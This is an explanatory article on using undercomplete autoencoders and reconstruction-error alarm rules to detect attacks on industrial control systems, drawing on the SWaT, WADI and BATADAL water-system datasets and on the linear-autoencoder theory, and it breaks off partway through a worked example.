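# Undercomplete autoencoders for detecting attacks on industrial control systems: reconstruction error as an alarm signal

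## Control systems, sensor records and autoencoders

An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of sensors, actuators, controllers and networks that runs a physical process such as water treatment or power distribution. An attacker who breaks into one can do physical harm, for instance by overflowing a tank or cutting off a supply. Such an attack usually disturbs the plant's measurements, so one way to detect it is to train a neural network on records of normal operation and look for readings that the network fits poorly. The undercomplete autoencoder, among the simplest networks for this job, compresses each set of readings into fewer numbers and then rebuilds the readings from those numbers. The difference between the original and rebuilt readings is the reconstruction error, and a large error can trigger an alarm.

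NIST, the US standards institute, classes control systems as operational technology, meaning programmable equipment that interacts with the physical world. Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026) write in *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* that reported attacks on operational networks rose from about 300 a year to 1,600 over the past decade, and they think the true number is much higher.

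### One tank and its controller

The Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD) built a small working water treatment plant, SWaT, for security research. *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017) lists the devices around the plant's first tank. A level transmitter, LIT-101, measures the height of the raw water, and a flow meter, FIT-101, measures the inflow. Both are sensors, which convert a physical quantity into an electronic value. A motorised valve, MV-101, lets water in, and a pump, P-101, sends it on to the second stage of treatment. The valve and pump are actuators, which convert an electronic signal into a physical action.

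A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer, connects the two groups. It repeatedly reads the sensors, applies stored rules and sends commands to the actuators without human input. For a tank, the rules are mostly set points, such as the low level at which filling starts and the high level at which it stops. SWaT has six PLCs, one for each stage of treatment. The stages depend on each other because water from the first tank feeds the next one.

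The supervisory system, usually called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), sits above the PLCs. It gathers readings from all the controllers, shows them to operators and lets engineers change the controllers' logic. A database called the historian stores the readings. In SWaT it logged 51 values every second, one for each sensor or actuator. Nearly everything that follows is based on the resulting table, which has a column per device and a row per second.

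A reading from LIT-101 passes through a controller and a network before the historian records it in the table, and an intruder can change it on the way. The recorded water level can therefore differ from the actual level.

### How attacks show up in process data

An intruder can enter through the operator's screen, the engineering workstation, the network, the PLC or the field devices. Kravchik and Shabtai (2019), in *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*, argue that a detector that uses process data can work regardless of the entry point. Attackers usually aim to change the physical process, which obeys fixed laws. If a valve opens and the water level does not rise as usual, either someone has falsified the reading or the sensor is faulty.

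Falsifying readings is the most direct kind of attack. In one SWaT attack that Goh and colleagues describe, the attackers switched off pump P-101 and held the reported level of the first tank at 700 mm for 12 minutes, aiming to overflow it. The plant took nearly two hours to settle afterwards. Attackers can also falsify readings gradually. *DAICS* (2020) describes an attack that lowered a reported water level by half a millimetre per second for seven minutes, or 210 mm in all. Each reading in that sequence may look normal on its own, but the falling level is inconsistent with the flows.

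In a malicious command attack, the attacker starts a pump or opens a valve directly, or alters the controller so that its outputs no longer follow from its inputs, without tampering with the sensors. Zhou, Sourav and colleagues (2025), in *SRLR*, study attacks that alter the controller, in which an intruder reaches the PLC through a compromised workstation or tampers with its built-in software. Changing a set point is subtler because the controller still applies its rule correctly, but with the wrong number. In the data, the pump then switches at levels where it never switched before.

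In a replay attack, the attacker hides other attacks by recording normal readings and later feeding them to the supervisory system in place of the current ones. Stuxnet, the malware that targeted nuclear centrifuges in Iran, combined replay with malicious commands. Because the replayed values are genuine normal readings, someone who inspects only that signal may find nothing wrong.

*Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms* (Taormina, Galelli and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated attack on a tank called T1. One PLC measures the tank's level and sends it to another PLC, which runs two pumps. One pump starts when the level drops below 4 metres, and the other when it drops below 1 metre. The attackers replaced the transmitted level with a constant 0.5 metres, so both pumps ran for all 60 hours of the attack, and the tank filled to its limit of 6.5 metres and overflowed. The attackers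 also added a varying offset to the level sent to SCADA, which hid the rise from the operators.

The record of that attack still contained evidence, because a moderate tank level is inconsistent with two pumps that never stop. Taormina and colleagues conclude that methods that analyze many signals jointly may suit the task better than methods that follow one signal at a time. An autoencoder that takes all the columns at once is a joint method, but its advantage shrinks as the attacker falsifies more of the related signals so that they agree with one another.

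### Why the training data contain no attacks

*Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024) gives the standard reasons for not training a classifier on labelled examples of attacks and normal operation: attack data from control systems are rare, and it is hard to generalise from them. Kravchik and Shabtai add that such a classifier covers only the attacks its designers thought to model. The number of possible attacks is enormous, since an intruder can choose any combination of devices, values, starting states and durations.

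Seven teams entered the competition that Taormina and colleagues organised. The one whose summary describes training a classifier on periods with and without attacks found three of the seven test attacks and came last. This is limited evidence against supervised classification, since one team's failure may have many causes, but the organisers also warned that the method is a doubtful choice with so few recorded attacks.

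Another approach is to write down the physics and the control rules and check the readings against them. This can work very well, as it did for the winning team, which compared the readings with a hydraulic simulation of the network. However, the organisers had given every contestant the network model that generated the data, and a real utility does not have such a model. Zhou and colleagues report that several state-owned operators they worked with classify their PLC code as confidential, and that some of the logic belongs to vendors and is closed even to the operators. The same operators are usually willing to let a contractor passively record what goes in and out of the controllers. Records of normal running are therefore the easiest thing for a defender to get.

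Because the model trains only on records that supposedly contain no attacks, those records must cover the plant's normal range of behaviour, or ordinary events will look abnormal. The detector also cannot distinguish attacks from faults, since a stuck sensor or a failing pump can raise the error just as an intruder can. Fung and colleagues call this kind of training unsupervised, while Koistinen and colleagues call it semi-supervised.

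### Autoencoders and reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network trained to reproduce its own input. Its encoder turns the input into an inner representation, called the code, and its decoder turns the code into an output the same size as the input. The autoencoder is undercomplete when the code contains fewer numbers than the input.

Let *x* be a list of *n* readings, for example the 51 SWaT values from one second, or those values over several seconds in a row. Let *f* be the encoder, which produces a code of *k* numbers with *k* smaller than *n*, and let *g* be the decoder. The reconstruction error is then

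$$E(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(x_i-\hat{x}_i\right)^2,\qquad \hat{x}=g(f(x)).$$

The reconstruction error *E* is the squared difference between each reading and its rebuilt version, averaged over all the readings. The residual is the difference for a single sensor or actuator at a single moment. Training adjusts the weights in *f* and *g* until *E* is small, on average, over the normal records. Some designs use a slightly different average, and every design also needs a rule for turning errors into alarms.

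The small code prevents the network from simply copying its input. If *k* were as large as *n*, the network could pass every reading straight through, and the error would be near zero for normal and abnormal readings alike. A smaller code forces the network to use regularities in the readings. Suppose a record has only three signals: whether a valve is open, the inflow, and the speed at which the tank level rises. In normal running all three are high together or zero together, so one number is enough to rebuild them. If an attacker freezes the level reading while the valve is open, the recorded speed is zero while the other two signals are high, a combination that did not occur in training. If the network returns something close to one of the two familiar patterns, at least one of the three signals will be wrong. This is not guaranteed, because nothing in the training procedure penalises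 the network for rebuilding an abnormal combination well.

Zhong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection*, clearly distinguish reconstruction from forecasting. A reconstruction model takes a window of readings up to the present and returns its version of that same window. A forecasting model takes a window and returns the readings that should come next, so its error can be calculated only once those readings arrive. Researchers often blur this distinction. Fung and colleagues, whose networks predict the next state of the plant, call the gap between prediction and observation "reconstruction error". Kravchik and Shabtai describe their autoencoder as adapted to prediction in one place and to sequence reconstruction in another.

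Reconstruction and forecasting models can miss different attacks. A reconstruction model receives the suspect reading as part of its input. *Deep Learning for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2022) treats this as an advantage, because forecasts tend to fail when a signal changes rapidly and continuously. But the model may also reproduce the suspect reading, and Zhong and colleagues list the accidental reconstruction of abnormal inputs as a frequent fault of standard autoencoders. A forecasting model cannot copy a reading it has not received, but it has a related weakness once an attack has lasted long enough to fill its input window with falsified data. Results from forecasting networks are therefore at best indirect evidence about autoencoders, even when papers use the same word for both kinds of error.

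### Three public data sets

Plant owners seldom publish their records, and most research on these detectors relies on a few public datasets from water systems. The three most relevant here are SWaT, WADI and BATADAL.

| | SWaT | WADI | BATADAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | physical testbed, water treatment | physical testbed, water distribution | simulated distribution network |
| Signals | 51 | 123 or 126 | 43 |
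| Interval between records | one second | one second | one hour |
| Normal operation | 7 days | 14 days | 365 days |
| Test period with attacks | 4 days | 2 days | 87 days |
| Attacks in the test period | usually 36 | 15 or 16 | 7 |
| Concealment | mostly none | partial | 4 of 7 attacks |

The standard SWaT record dates from December 2015. The researchers emptied all the tanks, then started the plant and ran it continuously for 11 days, so the first hours of the "normal" week show the tanks filling. They attacked the plant by intercepting network packets and altering sensor values on the way to the PLCs. Of the 36 attacks, 26 targeted a single point in a single stage. The attackers seldom hid the physical effects, so SWaT is an easier test in that respect than a real attack by a patient adversary.

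About 12% of the SWaT test records are labelled as attacks. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) reports that one attack lasted 598 minutes and each of the other 35 less than 30, so the longest accounts for more than a third of all attack time. The paper also reports that 14 of the 51 signals, from various pumps, never change during the training week. Some disturbances appear minutes after an attack begins and persist after it ends, according to the same paper, which is one of several reasons the labels are imperfect.

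Published counts of the attacks differ. Goh and colleagues give 36, Fung and colleagues work with 32, and the owner's page, SUTD's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, gives 41. The page also lists later recordings, including 136 hours recorded without attacks in 2017 and a run of about 100 hours from December 2023.

WADI comes from the same university and represents the next step in the water supply chain, where large tanks feed smaller consumer tanks. The attackers opened valves and falsified readings to cut off the consumers. SUTD's *Water Distribution (WaDi)* lists 123 sensors and actuators and 15 attacks, while Kravchik and Shabtai count 126 features and 16 attacks. In December 2019 the university issued a corrected version without the readings from periods when the plant was unstable. Papers that report results on WADI may therefore have used different rows.

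BATADAL is the data set of the 2017 competition. Its network, C-Town, is based on a real medium-sized town system with seven storage tanks, eleven pumps and nine PLCs, but all the readings are simulated. A second training file, about six months long according to SUTD's *BATtle of Attack Detection Algorithms (BATADAL)*, contains attacks with approximate labels. The seven test attacks last between 30 and 100 hours each and cover 407 of the 2,089 test hours. In four of them, the attackers also falsified the data that reached SCADA, three times by replay. Because the data are simulated, it is known exactly when each attack began and ended. However, the simulation leaves out much of the messiness of a real plant, and water demand in C-Town is fairly regular all year.

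### Precision, recall and F1

Most papers summarise a detector's performance with precision, recall and F1. If a 100-hour record contains 10 hours of attack, and a detector flags 12 hours, 8 of them within the attack, then precision is the share of flagged time that falls within the attack, 8 out of 12, or 0.67. Recall is the share of attack time that the detector flags, 8 out of 10, or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, twice their product divided by their sum, or 0.73 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so perfect recall cannot compensate for very poor precision.

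Taormina and colleagues ranked the teams by a different score, but they also published the counts needed to calculate the three measures. One team used principal component analysis (PCA), a linear method that compresses data onto the few directions in which they vary most. It flagged 341 of the 407 attack hours and 5 normal hours, for a precision of 0.99, a recall of 0.84 and an F1 of 0.91. Another team, whose method included a probabilistic model related to the autoencoder, flagged 349 attack hours and 541 normal hours, for a precision of 0.39, a recall of 0.86 and an F1 of 0.54.

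These measures are based on time, so they can differ considerably from a count of attacks detected. A third team detected all seven attacks with only 14 hours of false alarms, but its F1 was 0.48 because it flagged just 134 of the attack hours. An operator might prefer that detector to the one with 541 hours of false alarms. On SWaT, measuring by time can instead favor a detector that misses most attacks. One that flagged all of the single long attack and missed every other attack would still have a recall above one third.

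F1 also depends on how much of the record is under attack. A detector that always raised the alarm would score about 0.33 on the BATADAL test set and about 0.21 on SWaT, so F1 scores on the two sets are not directly comparable.

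## How the detector is built, from sensor record to alarm

In work published in 2019, Kravchik and Shabtai found that the simplest undercomplete autoencoder detected attacks better than the more elaborate ones they tried. These included recurrent autoencoders, which carry information from one reading to the next, and variational autoencoders, which push the codes towards a chosen probability distribution. Their design combines a network that rebuilds the readings with a rule that turns the residuals into alarms. An engineer can change either part without changing the other, and published detectors differ at least as much in the rule as in the network.

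### Preparing the records

The columns of a plant record differ greatly in scale. SWaT records a tank level in hundreds of millimetres and the state of a pump as 1 or 2. If a network trained on these raw numbers, errors in the levels would make up almost all of the squared error, and training would do little to improve the rebuilding of the pumps. Kravchik and Shabtai therefore rescale every signal to run from 0 to 1:

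$$x'=\frac{x-x_{\min}}{x_{\max}-x_{\min}}$$

Here $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$ are the signal's smallest and largest values in the training record. A scaled error of 0.1 is then a tenth of the signal's normal range, whether the signal measures level, flow or acidity. Kravchik and Shabtai (2018), in *Detecting Cyberattacks in Industrial Control Systems Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe this step in more detail for a forerunner of the design. They store the training minimum and maximum, apply them unchanged to the test data, and scale on/off signals the same way as continuous ones.

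Later readings can therefore fall outside the range from 0 to 1. According to *DAICS*, one SWaT analyser, AIT402, stayed between 153 and 236 millivolts in the training record but reached 328 in the test record, which scales to 2.1. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* uses the same scaling but clips test values to between −4 and 5 so that one extreme signal cannot dominate the overall score.

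The formula divides by zero for any signal that never changes during training. SWaT has 14 such signals, and an implementer has to make an exception for them, for instance by dividing by 1. Dropping them would be easier, but the detector would then miss a pump that never ran in the training week and starts during an attack. Such a start is useful evidence, although a standby pump may also start for ordinary reasons.

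In 2018, Kravchik and Shabtai also discarded the first 16,000 seconds of the SWaT training record, nearly four and a half hours, because the plant was unstable while its tanks filled. In 2019 they removed several more signals whose normal values shifted between recordings, part of the larger problem that plants change over time.

The next step is to thin out the record. Kravchik and Shabtai keep one reading every 5 seconds for SWaT and every 10 seconds for WADI, while BATADAL's readings are already hourly. Levels and flows change little within a second, so most one-second records nearly repeat the one before. Thinning saves computation, and Kravchik and Shabtai add that it helps to prevent overfitting, in which a network fits accidental details of its training record that will not recur. It also makes a sequence of the same length cover more time, so seven SWaT readings span 30 seconds instead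 of 6. A disturbance shorter than 5 seconds can fall between two readings, but this hardly matters in SWaT, where the shortest attack lasts 100 seconds.

They then cut the thinned record into short, overlapping sequences. Successive level readings can show whether the tank is filling, which a single reading cannot. Kravchik and Shabtai tested the autoencoder with sequences of 1, 3, 5 and 7 readings.

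### The layers of the network

Take BATADAL with three readings per sequence. It has 43 signals, so the input consists of 3 × 43 = 129 numbers.

An optional first layer adds Gaussian noise (small random numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution) to the input, and the network learns to reproduce the clean sequence. The noise in one signal is unrelated to anything else, so the network can remove it only by using the relations between the signals to correct each reading. Kravchik and Shabtai also found that the noise makes it harder for an attacker to craft readings that evade the detector.

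A fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every input, then widens the sequence threefold, to 387 numbers. Although the network is meant to compress, Kravchik and Shabtai widen the input first to enlarge the "hypothesis space", the set of functions that the network can represent. Each number is a weighted sum of readings passed through a nonlinear function. This function is either ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, or tanh, which squeezes all values into the range from −1 to 1. For example, one of the numbers might be positive only when a pump runs while its tank is nearly empty. Without a nonlinear function somewhere, all the layers together would amount to a single linear map, and the network could compress no better than PCA.

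The encoding layer flattens the sequence into a single list and compresses it into the code. Kravchik and Shabtai got their best results with a code half the size of the input, which would be 64 numbers here. The decoder turns the code back into 129 numbers, without a second widening step.

It is unclear whether "half" means half of the 129 original readings, which is 64 numbers, or half of the 387 numbers in the widened sequence that the encoding layer receives, which is 193. A code of 193 numbers would be larger than the original input, so the network would not be strictly undercomplete. Kravchik and Shabtai report that their BATADAL network for three readings takes 587 kilobytes. If all the layers are fully connected and each weight takes four bytes, a code of 64 numbers implies about 326 kilobytes and a code of 193 about 587. The sizes they report for 1, 5 and 18 readings also fit the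 larger code to within about 3%. This evidence is circumstantial, but anyone who rebuilds the detector should check the code size against the number of original readings.

The sequences are short because the size of the network grows with the square of the sequence length when every number connects to every other. The BATADAL network takes 67 kilobytes for one reading and about 21,000 kilobytes for a sequence of 18 readings.

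### Training and when to stop

Training minimises the reconstruction error over the whole sequence, counting every signal at every reading. Kravchik and Shabtai compared this with a version that counts only the error at the predicted points, and the whole-sequence version detected attacks much better. They do not explain the difference. One plausible reason is that if the error covers only part of the sequence, the code can drop information about the rest without raising the error.

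One pass through the training data is an epoch. Too few epochs leave large errors on normal readings, and too many lead to overfitting. The usual remedy is early stopping, in which the engineer holds back part of the normal record as validation data, calculates the error on it after each epoch, and ends the training when that error stops falling. Kravchik and Shabtai did this in 2018, holding back a fifth of the normal record and setting a limit of 100 epochs. Because the validation error fluctuates, many implementations continue for a few epochs after it stops improving. The detector for cyber-physical systems described in *From Patterns to Threats* (2026) is trained until seven epochs pass without improvement, and the best weights are then restored.

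In 2019, Kravchik and Shabtai used a simpler rule, stopping training when the training error reached a target, usually below 0.1. This protects less against overfitting, because the training error often keeps falling after the validation error has started to rise. If the target is a mean squared error, it is also loose, since 0.1 corresponds to a typical error of about a third of a signal's range.

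Overfitting is especially harmful in this design because the alarm rule compares new errors with training errors. An overfitted network has very small errors on its training record, so its errors on ordinary new readings look large by comparison.

### From residuals to an alarm

Once the network is trained, the detector takes the absolute residual of each signal *i* at each moment *t* and divides it by the largest one that the same signal produced on the training data:

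$$r_{i,t}=\left|x'_{i,t}-\hat{x}_{i,t}\right|,\qquad R_{i,t}=\frac{r_{i,t}}{\max_{s\in\text{train}} r_{i,s}}$$

The division is necessary because some signals are much harder to rebuild than others. A residual of 0.05 may be routine for a noisy flow meter but never seen for a tank level. After the division, a value of 1 for any signal means the network is rebuilding it as badly as it did at the worst moment of the training record.

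The detector takes the largest normalised residual at each moment and compares it with the threshold τ. It raises an alarm at time *t* only if

$$\max_i R_{i,s}>\tau\quad\text{for every } s=t-w,\;t-w+1,\;\dots,\;t$$

where *w* is the persistence window. Because of the maximum, one badly rebuilt signal is enough. The persistence window is there because pumps and valves switch abruptly. If the network rebuilds a switch slightly too early or too late, the residual is large for a moment although nothing is wrong. The condition does not require the same signal to stay above τ throughout, so an attack that disturbs first a valve and then a level can still complete the window. But a single reading at or below τ restarts the count.

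Here is an invented example with four signals and a threshold of 1.5.

| Signal | Largest training residual | Normal moment: residual | Normal moment: normalised | Attack: residual | Attack: normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflow | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 1.20 |
| Tank level | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 3.00 |
| Valve | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Outflow | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
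| **Maximum** | | | **0.80** | | **3.00** |

At the normal moment, the largest value is 0.8, well below the threshold. During the attack, the value for the tank level reaches 3.0, three times its worst training error, so the detector counts the moment as abnormal. The inflow error is also larger than at any time in training, but its value of 1.2 would not have exceeded the threshold alone.

For example, if *w* is 12 and the readings are 5 seconds apart, the condition covers the 13 readings from *t* − 12 to *t*, which span 60 seconds. If the first abnormal reading comes at 10:00:00 and the level continues to be reconstructed poorly, the alarm sounds at 10:01:00. If the maximum dips to 1.4 at 10:00:40, the count restarts at 10:00:45 and the alarm sounds at 10:01:45. With these settings, a disturbance shorter than a minute causes no alarm, however large it is.

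A weakness of dividing by the largest training residual is that the divisor depends on a single moment. If the level sensor had produced one faulty reading during the training week, with a residual of 0.40, the same attack residual of 0.12 would have a normalised value of 0.3, and the detector would miss the attack. Testing on normal data would not reveal the problem, because a divisor that is too large only makes the detector raise fewer alarms. An engineer can guard against this by inspecting the moments with the largest training residuals before setting the divisor.

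### Choosing the threshold and the persistence window

Kravchik and Shabtai choose τ and *w* together, using only normal validation data. They decide how many false alarms to accept, try every pair from lists of candidate values, and discard the pairs that exceed the limit. Since the validation data contain no attacks, every alarm in them is false. From the remaining pairs they take the one with the smallest product of weights:

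$$(\tau,w)=\arg\min_{\tau,w}\;\omega_\tau\,\omega_w\quad\text{subject to}\quad |A(\tau,w)|\le FP_{\max}$$

Here $|A(\tau,w)|$ is the number of alarms in the validation data, $FP_{\max}$ is the accepted limit, and $\omega_\tau$ and $\omega_w$ are the weights of $\tau$ and $w$. Each weight is proportional to the value's position in its list of candidates, so candidate windows of 5, 10, 15 and 20 get weights of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Small values are better because a low threshold detects weaker disturbances and a short window detects briefer ones sooner. Weighting by position makes the two values comparable, although $\tau$ is a ratio and $w$ is a duration.

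Among pairs that trade threshold evenly against window length, the smallest product always belongs to a lopsided pair. Suppose, again as an invented case, that the candidate thresholds are 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5, and that three pairs only just satisfy the limit: τ = 2.5 with *w* = 5, τ = 2 with *w* = 10, and τ = 1.5 with *w* = 15. Their products are 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375, so the rule selects the first, which has a high threshold and a short window. That may be a poor choice for an operator who mainly fears slow, weak manipulation, for which a low threshold with a long window would be better. The result also depends on the candidate lists, because adding values to them changes the weights.

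The procedure's main attraction is that it requires no examples of attacks. But how reliably it limits false alarms depends on the validation data. A fifth of the SWaT normal record, excluding its unstable start, is about 27 hours. One false alarm in that period corresponds to nearly one a day in operation, and even zero false alarms would be weak evidence about the following month.

Fung, Srinarasi and colleagues (2022) also vary the threshold and the window together in *ICS Anomaly Detection Test Suite*. An example in their software combines windows of 1, 3, 5 and 10 readings with the 95th, 99th and 99.5th percentiles of the validation error, which gives 12 settings. *From Patterns to Threats*, by contrast, uses the threshold with the highest F1 on the validation data. This avoids tuning on the test set, but calculating F1 requires labelled attacks, so the method is of little use to a plant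 that has only normal records.

### Other common alarm rules

Many detectors use one average error for the whole plant instead of the largest error among the signals, so the main choices are how to average and where to set the threshold. Shalyga, Filonov and Lavrentyev (2018) describe one such detector, developed at the security company Kaspersky, in *Anomaly Detection for Water Treatment System based on Neural Network*. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026) applies a similar rule to aircraft engines. Some of the detectors in the table below forecast readings instead of reconstructing them, but the alarm rules work the same way for both kinds of error.

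| Detector | Score at each moment | Threshold | Protection against brief errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kravchik and Shabtai, 2019 | largest residual relative to its training maximum | chosen with *w* under a false-alarm limit | persistence window |
| Kravchik and Shabtai, 2018 | largest residual in standard deviations from its mean | found by experiment | persistence window |
| Fung and colleagues, 2024 | mean squared error over all signals | 99.95th percentile of validation error | none |
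| Shalyga and colleagues | mean absolute error, later refined | 99th percentile of training error | smoothing over time |
| *DAICS* | mean squared error over the sensors of one controller | mean plus one standard deviation of validation error, plus an adaptive part | 30 consecutive readings |
| *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS* | mean squared error over all signals in a window | mean plus, for example, 2.5 standard deviations of training error | none |

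Kravchik and Shabtai's 2018 rule is the closest relative of their later one. For each signal it takes the mean $\mu_i$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of the residuals and calculates

$$z_{i,t}=\frac{\left|r_{i,t}-\mu_i\right|}{\sigma_i}$$

before taking the maximum over the signals. The mean and standard deviation draw on the whole record, so a single faulty reading affects them much less than it affects the largest residual. On the other hand, a signal that is normally rebuilt almost perfectly has a tiny standard deviation, and one with rare but legitimate jumps can reach a very high *z* on an ordinary day. Dividing by the largest training residual handles such jumps better, provided that the training record contains them. In 2019 Kravchik and Shabtai kept both versions.

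They also tested the cumulative sum, a classical method that adds up deviations over time and raises an alarm when the total leaves set limits. It gave worse results and requires two settings per signal, or 102 for SWaT's 51 signals, while their own rule requires two in total.

A percentile threshold is easy to interpret because it fixes the share of normal readings that may exceed it. At the 99.95th percentile, one reading in 2,000 lies above the threshold. With one reading per second, that is about 43 readings a day if the plant keeps behaving as it did in the validation period. An operator could see anywhere from one to 43 alarms, depending on how these readings cluster, and a persistence window would suppress most of the isolated ones. *Fault Detection in Solar Thermal Systems using Probabilistic Reconstructions* (2025) tests the 95th and 99th percentiles and describes the percentile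 as a setting to tune with feedback from operation.

A threshold based on a mean and a standard deviation is harder to translate into a false alarm rate than one based on a percentile. If errors followed a normal distribution, about 0.6% would lie more than 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. But squared errors cannot fall below zero and are occasionally very large, so their distribution is lopsided and the true share may be quite different. A percentile does not assume a normal distribution, although a very high one depends on a few extreme readings.

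### Maximum or average

Averaging can hide a single bad sensor. Suppose that one of the 51 SWaT signals has an error of 0.3, almost a third of its range, and the network rebuilds the other 50 perfectly. The mean squared error is

$$\frac{0.3^2}{51}\approx 0.0018$$

The average error would be the same if all 51 signals were wrong by just 0.042 each, which might be ordinary noise. On a plant with that much noise, the attack would only double the average error. Under the maximum rule, the attacked signal's normalised residual would be 5 if its largest training residual were 0.06.

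Fung and colleagues describe an attack in SWaT that raised the reading of a chemical sensor, AIT504. The error for that sensor grew, but not enough to push the average over the threshold. The alarm came more than 100 seconds later, once the rest of the plant had responded and the total error had increased. Their network was a forecasting model, but averaging works the same way for an autoencoder's errors. A rule based on the largest single error might have raised the alarm sooner, depending on how large that sensor's errors had been in training.

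Using the maximum makes false alarms more likely as the number of signals grows, because any one of them can exceed the threshold by accident. If each of 51 signals independently exceeded it in one of every 10,000 normal readings, the maximum would exceed it in about one of every 200. The maximum also doesn't reflect how many signals deviate together. If an attack raises the normalised residuals of 20 signals to 1.4, a detector with a threshold of 1.5 raises no alarm, while an average might rise far above its normal level.

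Several detectors therefore use something in between. Shalyga and colleagues point out that an exceptional value can get lost in the mean, and they raise each error to a power *p* before averaging:

$$M_t=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|x_{i,t}-\hat{x}_{i,t}\right|^{p}$$

where *m* is the number of signals. With *p* = 2 this is the mean squared error, and as *p* grows the largest error increasingly determines the result. In the example with errors of 0.042 everywhere and 0.3 in one signal, the attack doubles the score at *p* = 2 but multiplies it by about 2,600 at *p* = 6. Shalyga and colleagues found *p* = 6 best in their experiments. They warn that a higher power leaves only outliers visible and increases the number of false alarms.

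They also give more weight to signals that are easy to predict. A signal's weight is proportional to the negative logarithm of its 99th-percentile error as a fraction of the largest error of any signal. This serves the same purpose as Kravchik and Shabtai's division, but the weights differ much less between signals. A signal whose 99th-percentile error is a thousandth of the largest error gets three times the weight of one whose 99th-percentile error is a tenth of it. Dividing by the error instead would give it a hundred times the weight.

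Shalyga and colleagues smooth the score over time instead of using a persistence window. Each new value is a weighted average of the current error and the previous smoothed value. Smoothing removes many false alarms but delays detection slightly. Because it takes the size of an error into account, one very large error can push the score over the threshold even if it is too brief to raise an alarm under a persistence window.

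*DAICS* reduces the dilution by averaging over fewer signals. It computes a separate mean squared error for the sensors connected to each controller, and raises an alarm if any group exceeds its threshold. In a group of five sensors, an error of 0.3 in one sensor gives a mean squared error of 0.018, ten times as much as among 51 signals. For pumps and valves, *DAICS* uses a stored list instead of a network. The list contains every combination of actuator states that occurred in training, 146 for SWaT, and any other combination is treated as abnormal. This method is simple and exact, but it also raises an alarm for any legitimate combination missing from the training record.

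*An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* describes another compromise. It fits a normal distribution to each signal's training errors and calculates the probability of an error at least as large as the current one. The score is the negative logarithm of that probability, summed over all signals. An error one standard deviation above the mean adds about 1.8 to the score, an error three above adds 6.6, and an error five above adds 15.1. Large errors therefore get disproportionate weight, but many moderate ones can still add up to an alarm.

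The same paper combined ten models with four scoring rules to find out which choice matters more. It evaluated each combination by the harmonic mean of precision over time and the share of attacks detected at least once. On SWaT, a set of autoencoders with one network per signal scored from about 0.1 to about 0.6, depending only on the scoring rule. With the best rule overall, which recalibrates itself during operation, every model but one scored between about 0.4 and 0.6. The paper set the thresholds using the true number of abnormal readings in the test set, which no operator would know, so the figures are useful for comparing rules but not for predicting performance in a plant.

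## Theory and constructed examples: what a small inner layer guarantees

All the alarm rules described so far assume that the network reconstructs abnormal readings badly. Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, split this assumption into two requirements. A network trained only on normal data must reconstruct normal data well, and it must reconstruct abnormal data badly. Training optimizes only for the first requirement. Any failure on abnormal data must therefore come from the network's structure, which in an undercomplete autoencoder mainly means the small code.

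A code of *k* numbers guarantees that the decoder's outputs all lie on a surface of at most *k* dimensions within the *n*-dimensional space of possible readings. The network can reconstruct a reading perfectly only if it lies on that surface. With 51 signals and a code of 10 numbers, a reading picked at random will almost certainly lie off the surface, but it may be only slightly off, and attackers do not pick readings at random. Detection therefore depends on where the surface runs outside the training data and how far an attack falls from it. Both can be calculated exactly for linear networks.

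### Linear autoencoders and PCA

Suppose that the encoder and decoder are both linear. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, proved that the squared training error then has a single minimum. At that minimum, the network projects every reading perpendicularly onto the subspace spanned by the *k* directions in which the training data vary most, exactly as PCA does. This overall map from input to output is unique. The weights are not, since one can multiply the code by any invertible matrix and undo this in the decoder. The result also holds for several linear layers in a row.

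Hervé Bourlard and Yves Kamp had derived the same subspace in 1988, and their analysis also covers some nonlinear networks. If everything after the code is linear, nonlinear functions at or before the code cannot bring the training error below that of PCA. An autoencoder therefore needs a nonlinear function in its decoder to reconstruct normal records better than PCA does with a code of the same size.

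The zero-error result takes two lines. Let $\mu$ be the mean of the training readings, and let the columns of the matrix $V$ be the *k* principal directions, each of length one and perpendicular to the others, so that $V^{\top}V=I$. The trained network computes

$$\hat{x}=\mu+VV^{\top}(x-\mu).$$

Now take any list $c$ of *k* numbers and form the reading $a=\mu+Vc$. The network returns

$$\hat{a}=\mu+VV^{\top}Vc=\mu+Vc=a.$$

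The reconstruction error is zero for every $c$, and the distance from $a$ to the mean is the length of $c$, which has no upper limit. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, revisit this old result as a warning about anomaly detection. They also show that moving outwards from the edge of the projected data can lead arbitrarily far from every training reading, not just from the mean.

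Baldi and Hornik found that the error for a reading outside the subspace is "exactly given by its distance to the subspace". Battikh and Lenskiy (2021), in *Latent-Insensitive Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection*, derive the same result by splitting a reading into a part inside the subspace and a part perpendicular to it. The error depends only on the length of the perpendicular part, not on its direction or on the part inside the subspace.

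### Two linked sensors

In one example, two level sensors measure the same tank, and their readings are scaled to run from 0 to 1 in the training data. The two readings always agree in training, so the training points lie along the direction (1,1) and one number is enough to encode them. The best linear network replaces both readings with their average.

| Reading | Rebuilt reading | Mean squared error | Meaning |
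|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | ordinary level |
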